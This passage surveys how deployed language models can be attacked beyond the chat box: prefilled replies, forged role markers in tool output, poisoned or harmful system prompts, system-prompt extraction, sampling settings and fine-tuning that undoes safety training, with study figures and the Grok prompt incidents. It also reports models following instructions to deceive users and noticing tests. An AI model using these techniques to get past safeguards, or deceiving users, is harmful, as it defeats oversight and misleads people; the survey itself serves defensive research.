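# Entry points of deployed language models beyond the chat prompt

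## How a request reaches a model and what an entry point is

A large language model is a program that reads text and writes a continuation of it. Some developers keep their models on their own servers and let people reach them through a chat application or an API, an interface that other software uses to send requests and receive replies. Others publish the model's parameters, known as its weights, so that anyone can run a copy. A jailbreak is any input or setting that gets a model to comply with a request its developer trained it to refuse. Much of the public discussion of misuse concerns what people type into a chat box, which is how most people use a model, but people can also introduce jailbreaks in other places.

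Suppose a garden centre runs an assistant on its website. A customer who has already asked about watering uploads a photograph of a yellowing leaf and asks what is wrong. The garden centre's software then sends a request to the company that hosts the model. A full request can have six parts.

| Field | Content in the example | Who controls it in a chat application | Who controls it through an API |
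|---|---|---|---|
| System prompt | Instructions to discuss only plants and to keep answers short | The application's builder | The caller |
| Earlier turns | The question about watering and the answer to it | The user writes the questions; the application keeps the record | The caller |
| User message | The new question and the photograph | The user | The caller |
| Start of the reply | The first few words of a diagnosis | The application's builder, if anyone | The caller, where the model accepts it |
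| Sampling settings | A moderate amount of randomness | The application's builder | The caller, where the model accepts them |
| Model name | One model from the provider's range | The builder, or the user through a menu | The caller |

The system prompt is text that an application's builder places before the conversation, usually hidden from the user. The prefill is the start of the reply, which the caller writes and the model continues. Temperature, the best-known sampling setting, controls how random the choice of words is. Here the garden centre is the API's caller, so its customer controls little beyond a question and a photograph. But anyone can become a caller by opening a developer account. Someone who runs a model on their own machine controls every row of the table, as well as the weights and the software around them.

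According to Anthropic's *Messages examples*, the caller supplies the whole conversation history with each request, and the earlier replies in it need not have come from the model.

Providers have recently reduced what a caller can set. Anthropic's request reference, *Create a Message*, has fields for the system prompt, earlier turns, images and the model name, but none for temperature. A prefill produces an error on models that do not support it, and Anthropic's *Migrating to Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1* lists both of those models as examples. OpenAI's *Create a model response* still lists a temperature between 0 and 2, but *Using GPT-6*, also from OpenAI, tells developers to remove that setting unless they have switched off the model's reasoning, which GPT-6 Astra does not allow. Parts of the garden centre's request would have to be removed before either company's model would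 accept it.

### From separate fields to one sequence

Before the model reads anything, software joins all the messages into a single prompt, so the model never receives separate fields. Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models and maintains widely used software for running them, explains this step in *Messages and Special Tokens*. The software follows a chat template, a fixed format that puts the system prompt, the user's messages and the replies in order, with markers to show whose text is whose. Many templates end with a marker that opens the assistant's turn. The software also splits the text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, each with a number in a fixed vocabulary. Photographs go through an encoder that turns them into lists of numbers, which in most current designs occupy positions in the same sequence as the text.

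What happens next is the same for every such model. Hugging Face's *Chat templates* calls it the critical insight for understanding chat models: whether or not a developer has trained them for chat, they continue a sequence of tokens. At each step the model computes

P(y_t | x, y_before_t)

where x is the whole formatted input, y_before_t is the part of the reply that already exists, and y_t is the next token. The model gives every token in its vocabulary a raw score, called a logit. The software turns the scores into probabilities, draws one token, adds it to the sequence and runs the model again. This goes on until the model produces a token that marks the end or the reply reaches its length limit. The probability of a complete reply is the product of these terms, one for each token.

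The formula also shows where an outsider can act. System prompts, earlier turns, user messages and images all change x. A prefill changes y_before_t, and the calculation is the same whether the model or the caller wrote those words. Sampling settings change only how the software draws a token from the scores. Further training or direct editing of the weights changes the function P.

### Safety training and external filters

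Safety training teaches a model to refuse harmful requests. It changes P so that a refusal becomes the likely continuation of a harmful request and a compliant answer becomes unlikely. The result is stored in the weights, spread among everything else the model has learned. A copy of the weights therefore includes the safety training, and someone who alters the weights can alter that training too.

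An external filter is a separate classifier that the provider runs around the model. It can check the input before it reaches the model, or the output before it reaches the caller. Anthropic's filters on Claude Sonnet 4.5 do both, for a deliberately narrow category of content. Anthropic's *Understanding Sonnet 4.5's API Safety Filters* defines that category as help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A filter can also end an answer while the caller is receiving it, as Anthropic's *Handle streaming refusals* describes. A block by a classifier and a refusal by the model can look alike to the caller. On Claude Fable 5, both arrive under the same label, but Anthropic treats them as distinct events and adds a code that identifies the classifier responsible.

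Each safeguard's position determines what it can catch. A prefill may get past safety training and still produce text that an output filter stops. Only safety training can stop a harmful request that falls outside the filter's categories. A downloaded model has no external filter unless the person running it installs one. The model name in a request also matters, because providers do not put the same filters on every model. Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback* tells developers that after a classifier declines a request, they can usually still get an answer from another Claude model. This fallback is meant for legitimate requests that a filter stops by mistake, but it also means that the choice of model partly determines which safeguards apply.

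### Entry points and exit points

Software security had terms for such places well before chatbots. In *An Attack Surface Metric*, Manadhata and Wing (2011) treat a program as a set of resources: its methods, its communication channels and the data items it shares with its surroundings. They define the attack surface as the subset of these resources that an attacker can use to cause damage. They identify this subset by looking for entry points, where data enters the system, and exit points, where data leaves it. Data can also enter indirectly, as when an attacker writes to a file that the program reads later.

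The idea carries over to language models with small changes. An entry point is a place where someone other than the model's developer can supply data or settings that change what the model does. An exit point is a place where the system outputs information. The attack surface consists of both. A user's message is clearly an entry point and the reply an exit point, but other cases are less obvious.

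Temperature is an entry point even though it carries no text, because raising it gives unlikely tokens a better chance and reduces the lead of the token that begins a refusal. Returned probabilities are only an exit point, since reading them changes nothing in the model. OpenAI's request format lets a caller ask for up to 20 of the most likely tokens at each position, with the log-probability of each. This feature is still part of the attack surface, because an attacker can see which changes lower the probability of a refusal from one attempt to the next and keep them.

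A fine-tuning job, in which a customer has the provider train a model further on the customer's own examples, may finish weeks before a request whose answer it affects. The model name may be the only part of that request that reveals the fine-tuning. This is Manadhata and Wing's indirect case, with the altered weights in place of the file. Wang and Luan (2026), in *AI Security in the Foundation Model Era*, make a similar grouping on different grounds. They put jailbreaks in the same class as harmful fine-tuning and poisoning (the planting of malicious training examples) because in all three, data act on a model. A web page that a tool fetches is also an indirect entry point, since its author can put text, including hidden instructions, into the model's sequence without sending a request.

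The definition is broad. It covers both a cap on reply length, which can do little more than cut an answer short, and access to the weights, which can undo safety training altogether. The number of entry points is therefore a poor measure of a system's exposure, which depends on how much each one lets an outsider change the reply and on the obstacles to doing so.

An entry point is also different from an attack technique. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (Nguyen, Menon and colleagues, 2026) compared eight techniques, including translating a request into a language that is rare in training data, wrapping it in science fiction, and placing twenty examples of harmful questions with compliant answers before it. All eight reached the model as prompt text, but a caller could also supply the twenty examples as forged earlier turns, or put the fictional frame in a system prompt or an image.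 Removing an entry point stops every technique that depends on it, but the same techniques can still be adapted to other entry points. Training a model against a technique has to hold at every entry point through which the technique can arrive.

### Levels of access

Researchers also sort attacks by how much of the model the attacker can see and change. An attacker with black-box access sends inputs and reads the text that comes back, while one with white-box access has the model's weights and can inspect every calculation and modify any part. Pelrine, Taufeeque and colleagues, in *Exploiting Novel GPT-4 APIs*, pointed out that real APIs often provide something between the two, which they called gray-box access. They found that three features OpenAI had added to its GPT-4 API were open to abuse: fine-tuning, function calling (by which the model triggers programs that the caller provides)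 and retrieval from a store of documents. Assistants built on GPT-4 readily disclosed the format of the functions available to them, for instance, and the researchers could make them execute arbitrary function calls. They concluded that any feature added to an API may create a new vulnerability.

Since then, providers have added tools for searching the web, running code and operating a computer, and they have withdrawn some older controls. According to Anthropic's *Claude Platform release notes* (2026), sampling settings and prefills worked on Claude Haiku 4.5 but can each return an error on its successor, released in October 2026.

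Preparing an attack can require more access to a model than delivering it. Greedy coordinate gradient, one of the eight techniques that Nguyen and colleagues compared, uses gradients computed from a model's weights to search for a string of twenty tokens that makes a refusal less likely. The search requires white-box access, but the finished string is ordinary text that an attacker can try in the prompt of a different model.

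### Attack success rate

The usual measure of an attack is its attack success rate, the share of harmful test requests that a model answers harmfully under attack. Testers often allow several tries per request and count the request as a success if any one of them works:

attack success rate = (requests with at least one success in K tries) / (all requests tested)

The number depends on the attack and the model, but just as much on the choice of requests, who or what judges the replies, and K.

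A technique's measured success rate can depend heavily on how replies are judged. Nguyen and colleagues tested eight techniques on three small open-weight models, Llama 2-7B, Vicuna-7B and Qwen3-8B, using the same 50 harmful requests. One judge was a keyword check that counted any reply without a stock refusal phrase as a success. Another was a larger language model, Qwen3-30B, which scored whether a reply refused, how specific it was and how convincing it was. Translation into rare languages succeeded in 144 of 150 cases (96.0%) by the keyword check but in only 4 of 150 (2.7%) by the language model. When the researchers read a set of 50 final replies from Vicuna, they found that 31 had only translated the request back into English. The keyword check counts such a reply as a success because it contains no refusal, even though it gives no help.

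Differences in strictness don't fully explain why the judges disagree. A third judge, a classifier trained on human preferences, found no successes for the science-fiction technique, while Qwen3-30B put its success rate at 37.3%. Nobody had checked Qwen3-30B against human labels for this task, so its figures can't be assumed correct either, though they look much more accurate than the keyword check's.

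The test set matters because some requests get harmful answers without an attack. With Qwen3-30B as the judge, Vicuna answered 24% of the 50 requests harmfully when the researchers sent them unmodified, and Llama 2 answered none. Greedy coordinate gradient scored 34% on Vicuna, a difference of only five requests.

As for the number of tries, the arithmetic is short. If each try succeeds independently with probability p, the chance of at least one success in K tries is 1 − (1 − p)^K. A 1% chance per try becomes about 60% over 90 tries, with no improvement in the attack. The number and arrangement of tries can even reverse a ranking. On Vicuna, repeated rewording of the request beat the science-fiction technique by 64% to 32% under the original settings, in which rewording had up to 25 tries and the science-fiction technique one. When the researchers limited both to five, rewording lost by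 16% to 66%. (They had also cut the number of separate searches that rewording could run, so the limit on tries does not explain the whole change.)

Repeating a request can produce a harmful answer without any attack. Nguyen and colleagues sent Llama 2 the 50 unmodified requests 100 times each, at a temperature of 0.8, the default in Ollama, a program for running models locally. With a single try per request, the model had no successes under any of the three judges. With 100 tries, half of the requests produced at least one harmful answer when judged by Qwen3-30B, while one of the researchers put the share at 42% after an informal reading. They suggest that safety training may make harmful answers rare without ruling them out, but they leave open how many of the extra successes are incoherent replies that the judge happened to count as harmful.

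## System prompts and role markers

A system prompt typically specifies what the application is for, which topics to avoid, what tone to use and which tools the model may call. The application sends it with every request, so anyone who controls the prompt can influence every conversation in the application. A user's message normally affects only that user's own conversations.

Role markers are the chat template's labels for system, user, assistant and tool text. In an older version of Anthropic's API, they were plain words that the developer typed into one long string, so a user could copy one exactly by typing the same words. Most current templates instead use special tokens, which are vocabulary entries reserved for the template. If someone spells out a special token in a message, the software is supposed to convert it into several ordinary tokens that look like the marker when printed.

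Reserved tokens should make roles easy to tell apart, but nothing forces a model to learn to use them. *Understanding and Mitigating Role Spoofing in LLMs* (Edelman, Edelman and colleagues, 2026) points out that the model only has to find the most recent special token and read the role name after it, which a two-layer transformer could do. The software attaches the role labels, but the weights determine how they affect the model's behavior. In ordinary training data, other cues predict the role almost as well, since short instructions usually come from users and structured data usually comes from tools. A model that relies on those cues makes few mistakes until someone sends it text whose style doesn't match its label.

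Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, tested whether role markers or writing style has more effect on how a model represents the role of a text. They wrapped identical passages of web text in the markers for five different roles and trained a simple classifier, or probe, to predict the role from the model's internal activations. Because the passages were identical, the probe could learn only from the effect of the markers. They then applied it to a short conversation about gardening in gpt-oss-20b, an open-weight model from OpenAI. With the correct markers, the probe gave the model's reasoning passages an average 85% probability of being reasoning. The average was 83% without any markers and 85% with the whole conversation marked as user text. These figures come from a single conversation, but the researchers found a similar pattern in other models when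 they put text in a user's style inside the markers for a tool's output.

Model developers also train models to rank the labels. Under this ranking, called the instruction hierarchy, the model should follow the application's developer over the user, and the user over anything a tool returns. Edelman and colleagues trace it to 2024 work by Wallace and colleagues. Anthropic's *Mid-conversation system messages and tool changes* says that system instructions take precedence when they conflict with a user's. The same page adds that Claude is trained to resist instructions that appear to work against the user, even in system text. So the ranking has exceptions, and the model has to judge when one applies.

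### Developers who write harmful system prompts

The ranking of system prompts above user messages helps developers who want harmful output. In *Assessing the System-Instruction Vulnerabilities of Large Language Models*, Modi, Menz and colleagues (2025) tested whether system instructions are enough to turn a general model into a health disinformation chatbot. They tested five models through their APIs: GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Llama 3.2-90B Vision and Grok Beta. According to The ASCO Post's *Study Finds AI Chatbots Are Vulnerable to Spreading Malicious False Health Information*, the researchers used system instructions to request incorrect answers in a formal, authoritative and scientific tone, then asked ten health questions.

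RT Magazine's *AI Chatbot Safeguards Fail to Stop Health Disinformation* reported that models including GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro produced disinformation very consistently and backed it with invented references. The researchers also examined publicly available GPTs, which are versions of ChatGPT that people configure and share through OpenAI's store, and found disinformation at a rate of 97%. That figure covers only the GPTs they examined, not the whole store. The victim of this kind of attack is the person asking the question, who sees a confident answer but not the instructions that produced it.

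Results from consumer chat applications can look better. *Cross-Sectional Evaluation of Medical Disinformation Safeguards in Consumer-Facing Large Language Model Platforms* found that ChatGPT and Claude resisted every type of prompt tried, while Copilot, Meta AI, Grok and Gemini showed substantial weaknesses. But the evaluators tested the applications as users, subject to whatever system prompt and moderation each company had installed, so the good results for ChatGPT and Claude don't show that the underlying models had become harder to misuse through a system prompt.

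Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Sonnet 5 compares the model with its predecessor, Sonnet 4.6. In about 2,900 sessions, a second model probed Sonnet 5 in simulated scenarios, where it could write the system prompt, play the user and invent tool results. A third model scored the transcripts. Sonnet 5 did better than Sonnet 4.6 on most measures of misuse but was somewhat more likely to go along with harmful system prompts. It was also more likely to follow system prompt instructions to deceive users, for instance by claiming to be human or by promoting a product without disclosing that it had been told to.

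Anthropic describes such behaviour as rare in absolute terms. It also cautions that the scores depend on the mix of scenarios and are useful mainly for comparing models, so they don't measure how often a determined developer would succeed. Another reason for caution is that in 6% of runs of Anthropic's most realistic evaluation, Sonnet 5 mentioned that it might be in a test, and its internal activations appeared to separate tests from real use even more often. Anthropic has so far seen only modest effects of this on behaviour.

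A developer can also weaken a model's safeguards by omitting safety instructions from the system prompt. In Anthropic's tests, Claude Opus 5 handled harmful requests better with the safety instructions in the system prompt of Anthropic's chat application than through the API without a system prompt. Anyone who calls the API directly starts without those instructions.

### Changes to someone else's system prompt

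An insider or intruder who alters an existing system prompt gets the same influence over an application that other people already trust. Guo and Cai (2025), in *System Prompt Poisoning*, give this attack a formal definition. Let s_t be the original prompt, s_p the altered one and f(s, x) the model's response to a user message x under system prompt s. The prompt s_p is poisoned if there is a non-empty set X of user messages such that

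f(s_p, x) ≠ f(s_t, x) for every x in X

The definition is loose because it doesn't require the new response to be worse, so a developer's spelling correction could satisfy it. Its useful part is X, because a larger set means the change affects more of the application's users.

Guo and Cai list several ways an attacker could get a malicious system prompt into an application. The attacker could exploit a flaw in the application or in a library it depends on, intercept traffic between the application and the model, or publish an application or library that already contains the prompt. The prompt can contain a direct instruction, such as one that biases the model's ratings, or worked examples with wrong answers. A subtler version uses examples with right answers but faulty reasoning, so that the model repeats the fault on new questions. In the experiments, poisoning the system prompt worked on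 mathematics, coding, logic and language tasks without any jailbreak technique, even when user prompts asked for step-by-step reasoning.

Safety training does not cover most instructions of this kind, so no jailbreak is needed. For example, a request to score restaurant reviews slightly lower looks like any other business rule.

The best-known real case involved Grok, the chatbot that Elon Musk's company xAI runs on the social network X. For several hours on 14 May 2025, Grok brought up "white genocide" in South Africa in reply to unrelated questions. The Decoder's *xAI reverses Grok's prompt changes after racist responses* (2025) describes such replies to a picture of a dog and a question about a baseball player. When users objected, Grok would apologise and then return to the subject.

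xAI's statement, which Platformer's *Great Replacement Grok and the age of adversarial AI* quotes, said that someone had made an "unauthorized modification" to the bot's prompt at about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time. The change directed Grok to give a specific response on a political topic. In a passage quoted in Bloomberg Law's *Musk's xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for 'White Genocide' Glitches* (2025), the company added that the change had circumvented its code review for prompts. It did not explain how, as heise online's *Manipulation of the system prompt* noted. xAI restored the earlier prompt and promised to publish its system prompts on GitHub, to stop employees from changing them without review, and to set up a monitoring team that would work around the clock. Two months later, Senator Hickenlooper's office's *Task Force Letter to xAI re Grok Antisemitism* (2025) was still asking which checks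 xAI had put in place.

A similar change had occurred earlier. In February, according to The Decoder, xAI blamed a former OpenAI employee for an instruction that kept Musk and Donald Trump from being named as sources of misinformation. Even after xAI removed the instruction, Grok's answers on that question stayed softer than before. The Decoder suggested that xAI might also be using other controls, such as fine-tuning. If so, a published prompt would only partly explain Grok's answers.

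In July 2025 Grok praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler", and its system prompt was again a suspected cause. Czopek (2025), in *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?*, reported that over the 4 July weekend xAI had added an instruction not to avoid politically incorrect claims. An outside programmer quoted by Fortune (2025) linked a rightward shift in Grok's answers to a prompt change.

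xAI gave a different explanation, which Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) reproduces at length. Late on 7 July, an update to code upstream of the bot pulled in a set of old instructions, and the update stayed live for 16 hours. Through experiments that included removing parts of the instructions, xAI's staff traced the behaviour to lines about being blunt, matching the tone and context of a post, and replying as a human would. These led Grok to echo extremist posts in the same thread. On this account, text in the model's input did cause the behaviour, but it got there through a software update and not through an edit to the system prompt. Reviewing edits to the prompt alone would not have caught it.

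xAI then used the prompt for repairs. As Willison (2025) recorded, Grok 4 had a separate problem: when someone asked for its surname, it searched the web and picked up the "MechaHitler" meme from there. xAI edited the system prompt to tell the model not to trust outside sources about its own identity.

### Forged role markers

Users of an application cannot normally edit its system prompt, but they can write text that looks as if it came from a more trusted role. So can the author of a web page or an email that an AI agent reads through a tool. The first defence is the tokenizer, the software that splits text into tokens. It determines whether a role marker typed inside a message becomes the token reserved for that marker or ordinary tokens that harmlessly spell it out.

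Forged role markers are not always converted into ordinary tokens. Zhan, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Same Bytes, Different Authority*, found that vLLM, a widely used program for running open models, passes a forged marker in a tool's output to the model as the real reserved token. Hugging Face's tokenizers have an option that turns such markers into ordinary tokens. The researchers used this difference to measure how much of an attack's strength comes from the reserved token itself. In each test, they planted a fake system turn in a tool's output and kept the text identical while changing how the markers were encoded. The attack succeeded if the model called the tool that the attacker had named.

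Spelling out the markers also adds between 7 and 33 tokens, which could affect the model for unrelated reasons. The researchers therefore built a control that kept the reserved tokens and added the same number of tokens elsewhere, by splitting ordinary words. Their measure is

Δ = attack success rate with reserved markers and added tokens − attack success rate with spelled-out markers

Δ was between 39 and 66 percentage points on Llama-3.1, GLM-4.5 and Seed-OSS-36B, so changing one step in the software could avoid most of the damage. On Qwen3-8B, Δ was only 8 points. That model could still recognise the fake turn from its wording while reasoning, and suppressing its reasoning raised Δ to 50 points.

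The option has gaps, however. It only covers tokens that a model's configuration declares to be special. Zhan and colleagues examined the 400 most-downloaded chat models on Hugging Face, which share 67 distinct tokenizer configurations. In 33 of these, covering 255 of the models, the option left the markers around tool output untouched. An attacker can also search for ordinary tokens whose internal representation lies close to that of a reserved marker, and the researchers found such tokens in three of the four model families. (Altered chat templates in downloaded model files are a separate problem, which belongs with direct access to the weights.)

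Even if conversion were perfect, the model would still tend to infer a text's role from its appearance. Edelman and colleagues tested closed models with forged markers that only resembled the real ones, combined with text written in the style of a user. In AgentDojo, a test environment for attacks on AI agents, they planted malicious instructions in tool output and counted how often each model carried them out. As a control, they had the user give the same instructions directly.

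| Model | Ratio of planted to user-given | Followed when planted in tool output | Followed when the user gave the instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 103.6% | 29.7% | 28.6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 96.3% | 45.2% | 46.9% |
| GPT-5.4 | 96.2% | 47.8% | 49.8% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 92.6% | 61.7% | 66.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 65.9% | 43.2% | 65.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 63.1% | 22.0% | 34.8% |

The ratio is the relevant measure of role confusion. Claude Opus 5 refused most of these instructions, but it refused them about as often when they came from a real user, so the forged instructions worked almost as well as real ones. In a second test with harmless tasks, the planted instruction succeeded more than 95% of the time on every model except Gemini 3.1 Pro, where the rate was 72.5%. The set-up favoured the attacker because it allowed any text in the tool output and escaped no characters.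 An application that cleans tool output before passing it to the model should do better.

These results seem to conflict with those of Zhan and colleagues, who found that forgeries are much less effective without the reserved tokens. The two studies used different models and different forgeries. A likely explanation is that a capable model can recognise a fake turn from wording and layout alone, as Qwen3-8B did when it was allowed to reason, but neither study tested this on both sets of models.

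Both studies put the forgery in a tool's output. Ye and colleagues also tried it in the user's own message, with text that imitated the model's reasoning and argued for compliance. They used 313 harmful requests from StrongREJECT, a standard benchmark. Without the forgery, the six models they tested gave harmful answers to between 0% and 4% of the requests. With it, the rate exceeded 80% for the two gpt-oss models and o4-mini, and ranged from 17% to 52% for three GPT-5 models. The forgery's style mattered much more than the quality of its argument. Absurd justifications succeeded 60% of the time and plausible ones 63%, but when another model rephrased the forgeries to keep the argument without the look of the target's reasoning, success fell from 61% to 10%.

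A user can also try to override a system prompt without copying any marker, by claiming special authority or announcing new rules. Ye and colleagues found that even a plain statement about where text came from can change the role a model assigns to it.

Training against one kind of forgery may not help with another. Edelman and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3.5-27B to resist forgeries that relied on content, but the model remained vulnerable to forgeries that copied the structure of a turn. As a defence, they propose probes that flag any passage whose apparent role differs from its actual one. In their tests, the probes separated clean and forged examples almost perfectly. The probes need access to a model's activations, so only the provider can run them on a closed model.

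### System messages in mid-conversation

Until 28 May 2026, developers using Claude's API could give system instructions only at the start of a request. On that date, Anthropic launched mid-conversation system messages with Claude Opus 4.8 (Anthropic, 2026). A developer in *Multiple system messages?*, a discussion on OpenAI's developer forum, was already inserting system prompts mid-conversation by February 2025.

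The feature exists mainly to save money. Providers can store the processed form of a conversation's opening and reuse it, but any edit to the system prompt makes the stored copy useless. Adding a message at the end keeps the copy usable and also avoids the errors that some newer models return when a caller edits the system prompt and then sends back the model's earlier reasoning.

Later system messages are useful to attackers mainly because they take precedence over earlier ones, including the original system prompt. If an application copies a web page or a tool's output into such a message, whoever wrote that text gains the developer's authority without having to forge a role marker. Anthropic warns developers against this, but on most models that support later system messages, it also recommends using them to relay what a user types while the model is busy with a task. The application is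 supposed to introduce that text as the user's, and the protection then depends on the model taking that description into account.

For Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Claude Haiku 5.5, Anthropic advises putting the user's words in the user's turn rather than in a system message. These models are trained to resist instructions hidden in tool output, and they may ignore a genuine system message that comes directly after tool output. Learned role separation can therefore also fail by making a model reject legitimate text.

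### Extraction of hidden system prompts

A model's replies can also reveal the developer's instructions in the system prompt. The prompt is part of the text the model reads, so the model can repeat it, and users have found many ways to ask for it.

Yang, Zeng and colleagues (2026) measured how often extraction queries reveal an application's system prompt in *Understanding and Mitigating Prompt Leaking Attacks in Real-World LLM-Based Applications*. They chose 200 applications on each of six commercial platforms, including OpenAI's GPT Store, Quora's Poe and ByteDance's Coze. They sent each of the 1,200 applications a set of queries collected from security communities, repeating every query ten times. Where they could, they asked the developer to confirm that the output was the system prompt. Otherwise, they required consistent content in at least seven of the ten replies, and two researchers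 had to agree.

By these criteria, 1,064 applications, or 89%, leaked. The rate ranged from 81.0% to 93.5% across the platforms. The second check can be wrong, since a model might invent the same plausible prompt repeatedly, but that could hardly explain a rate this high.

About 52% of the leaking applications had instructions in their prompts not to reveal them, so such an instruction often fails. The figure doesn't show how much the instruction helps, because nobody could check how many of the applications that didn't leak also had one. Yang and colleagues suggest that the instruction fails because the model's attention shifts from it towards the attacker's query in the first part of a reply. Their defence adds trained vectors after the instruction to hold the model's attention there. It matched the leakage resistance of the strongest existing defences and kept the application over 33%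 more usable on average. *ProxyPrompt*, by Zhuang, Nicolae and colleagues, replaces the original prompt with a substitute.

Whether a system prompt is worth protecting depends on what it contains. Every leaked prompt revealed enough about how the application worked for someone to copy it, so a developer whose product is largely a good prompt has a commercial reason to hide it. There is also a security reason. About 5% of the leaked prompts described workflows, such as the tools an application could call and their inputs, and 0.8% contained internal rules against jailbreaks. An attacker who knows these rules can write requests that get around them.

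Relying on secrecy is risky because system prompts leak so often. According to tianpan.co (2026), the security organisation OWASP advises developers to treat the system prompt neither as a secret nor as a security control. The most serious leaks that Yang and colleagues found support this advice. In 1.6% of cases the prompt contained access credentials such as API keys, including a mapping service's key in a popular travel planner. Keeping the key out of the prompt would have eliminated the risk of exposing it there, which better concealment could only have reduced. Permissions are also better enforced outside the prompt, since the software that fetches records can block access to restricted ones, while an instruction in the prompt doesn't guarantee that the model will follow it.

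Secrecy may still slow down a casual attacker or a competitor, but it also prevents users from seeing whether an application has instructions to mislead them. All six platforms acknowledged the leaks, and two of them, Alibaba and Baidu, classed them as medium-severity vulnerabilities.

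## Prefilled replies and edited conversation history

Prefilling a reply is a simple way to control its format. Suppose the garden centre's software needs a list of plant names in a format it can parse. Its developer can start the reply with an opening bracket, and the model will usually continue with the list and skip the friendly introduction. An attacker can use the same field to start the reply with words that imply the model has already agreed to a harmful request.

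Struppek, Gleave and Pelrine (2026), in *Exposing the Systematic Vulnerability of Open-Weight Models to Prefill Attacks*, define the technique formally. Let p_1, …, p_k be the k tokens that the caller supplies. The software skips the first k steps of generation, and the first token that the model contributes comes from

y_(k+1) ~ P( · | x, p_1, …, p_k)

where x is the formatted input, including the request. A refusal would normally begin in the tokens that the caller has just filled in.

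Asking for a certain opening in the prompt gives a caller less control than writing that opening into the reply. The request becomes part of x, and the model still produces every token of its reply, so it can refuse from the first word. An invented earlier turn is also part of x. The caller writes a complete reply and places it in the history as the model's own. The model then starts a new reply, which can open with a refusal. Anthropic calls an invented complete reply a full-turn prefill and an unfinished one a partial-turn prefill.

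### Shallow safety alignment

*Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (Qi, Panda and colleagues, 2024) gives the standard explanation of why prefills work. The paper studies Llama-2-7B and Gemma-7B, two open-weight models, each available as a base model without safety training and a chat model with it. On 330 harmful instructions, the chat version of Llama began its reply with one of two stock refusal phrases 96.1% of the time.

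The researchers then put short refusal phrases at the start of the base models' replies. Without these prefills, base Llama gave harmful answers to 68.6% of the instructions, as judged by GPT-4. With them, the rate fell to between 2.1% and 16.4%, depending on the phrase. The rate for base Gemma fell from 85.4% to between 1.0% and 14.1%. Base models have learned from ordinary text that compliance rarely follows a refusal, so when a reply starts with a refusal, they keep refusing. Safety training could therefore make a model look safe by teaching it little more than to start its replies with a refusal.

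To find out whether training had taken this shortcut, Qi and colleagues compared the chat and base versions token by token. They fed both versions the same harmful answers and measured, at each position, how far apart their probabilities for the next token were. The gap was much larger over the first few tokens than later on. They call this pattern shallow safety alignment. If h is a harmful answer and h_1 its first token, then

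P(h | x) = P(h_1 | x) × P(rest of h | x, h_1)

Training can push the product close to zero by lowering only the first factor. The second factor can stay high, and a prefill supplies h_1, so the model does not have to generate it.

Qi and colleagues suggest that ordinary training methods lead to this result. People who write example replies don't start a harmful answer and then refuse halfway through. In reinforcement learning, a model that has learned to open with a refusal almost never produces a harmful beginning, so training has few chances to penalise what would follow. The chat version of Llama gave harmful replies 42.1% of the time when the researchers prefilled the first five tokens of a harmful answer, and 57.0% of the time when they prefilled 40.

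The same pattern helps explain why safety training is easy to undo. Qi and colleagues fine-tuned the chat version of Llama on 100 harmful questions with harmful answers. Its rate of harmful answers rose from 1.5% to 22.4% after two updates to the weights, 76.4% after four and 87.9% after six. The model's probabilities changed most at the first few tokens, where its safety training had been concentrated.

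One defence is a fine-tuning objective that penalises changes to the model's probabilities strongly for the first five tokens of a reply and weakly after that. After fine-tuning on harmful examples with this objective, Llama gave harmful answers 4.6% of the time, compared with 88.9% under the usual objective. For a version of the attack that plants a hidden trigger, the rate was 10.9% instead of 90.9%. On harmless tasks, Llama did slightly worse than under the usual objective at summarising conversations (a score of 50.1 against 51.7) and worse by a larger margin at school mathematics (37.4% of answers correct against 41.7%), although Gemma did no worse at mathematics. A provider can impose this objective on customers who use its fine-tuning service, but not on someone who has the model's weights.

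### Later findings on the mechanism

Qi and colleagues showed where a safety-trained model's output differs from a base model's. *Breaking Refusal in the First Half* (Kwon, 2026) examines how a prefill affects the calculations inside the model, which Qi and colleagues did not study. Kwon's experiments used small open models, mainly Qwen2.5-1.5B.

A transformer reads text in order, and a prefill comes after the request, so the model's internal state at the end of the request is the same with or without a prefill. Kwon trained a probe on that state to tell harmful requests from harmless ones. On 100 harmful requests, a short affirmative prefill cut refusals from 100% to 3%. The probe gave the requests that the model answered an average score of 0.975, where 1 means harmful, compared with 0.055 for harmless requests. The model's internal state therefore contained the information that the request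 was harmful, but with the prefill this wasn't enough to make the model refuse.

Kwon then added the harm signal back at different points in the reply. Adding it to the first half, which covered the prefill and about seven more tokens, restored refusals in 42% of cases. Adding it to the whole reply did no better, at 41%. Adding it to the second half at double strength restored refusals in 6%, and adding it to a single token at the start restored them in 9%. These results support the idea that refusal depends on the beginning of a reply, but on several tokens rather than just the first.

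Another experiment tested whether a prefill switches off a dedicated safety mechanism. Kwon blocked the early part of the reply from attending to the prefill, which raised refusals from 3% to 24%. Blocking the same amount of attention to other text gave a refusal rate of 1%. The base model, which has no safety training to switch off, responded similarly. The block cut harmful content from 64% to 25%, while the control left it at 64%. Kwon concludes that a prefill works mostly through the general tendency of language models to continue a text consistently. Safety training affects what happens when that tendency weakens, because it lets the chat model refuse instead.

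This adds a second effect to the one Qi and colleagues described. A prefill skips the tokens where safety training is strongest, and it also pushes the model towards compliance, as it would even in a model with no safety training. A developer who wants a model to resist prefills has to train it to break off text that it would otherwise continue.

Kwon ran most of the causal tests on models with fewer than four billion parameters and detected refusals by matching phrases. The attack also worked on larger models, though less completely. Qwen2.5-7B still refused 24% of the harmful requests after the prefill, and the 14-billion-parameter version of Phi-3 refused 15%.

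### Prefill attacks on recent open models

Struppek and colleagues ran the largest test of prefills so far, on 50 open-weight models from six providers. They used 23 attack strategies and 179 harmful requests, most about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Each strategy had five variants per request, so an attacker had 115 tries per request. Another language model wrote most of the prefills.

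Two models judged the replies without seeing the prefills. One gave each reply a score for how much it would help with the harmful request, and the other labelled it harmful or not. A reply counted as a success only if the first judge scored it at 0.8 or more out of 1 and the second called it harmful. This is much stricter than checking for a refusal phrase. The researchers reported two main rates:

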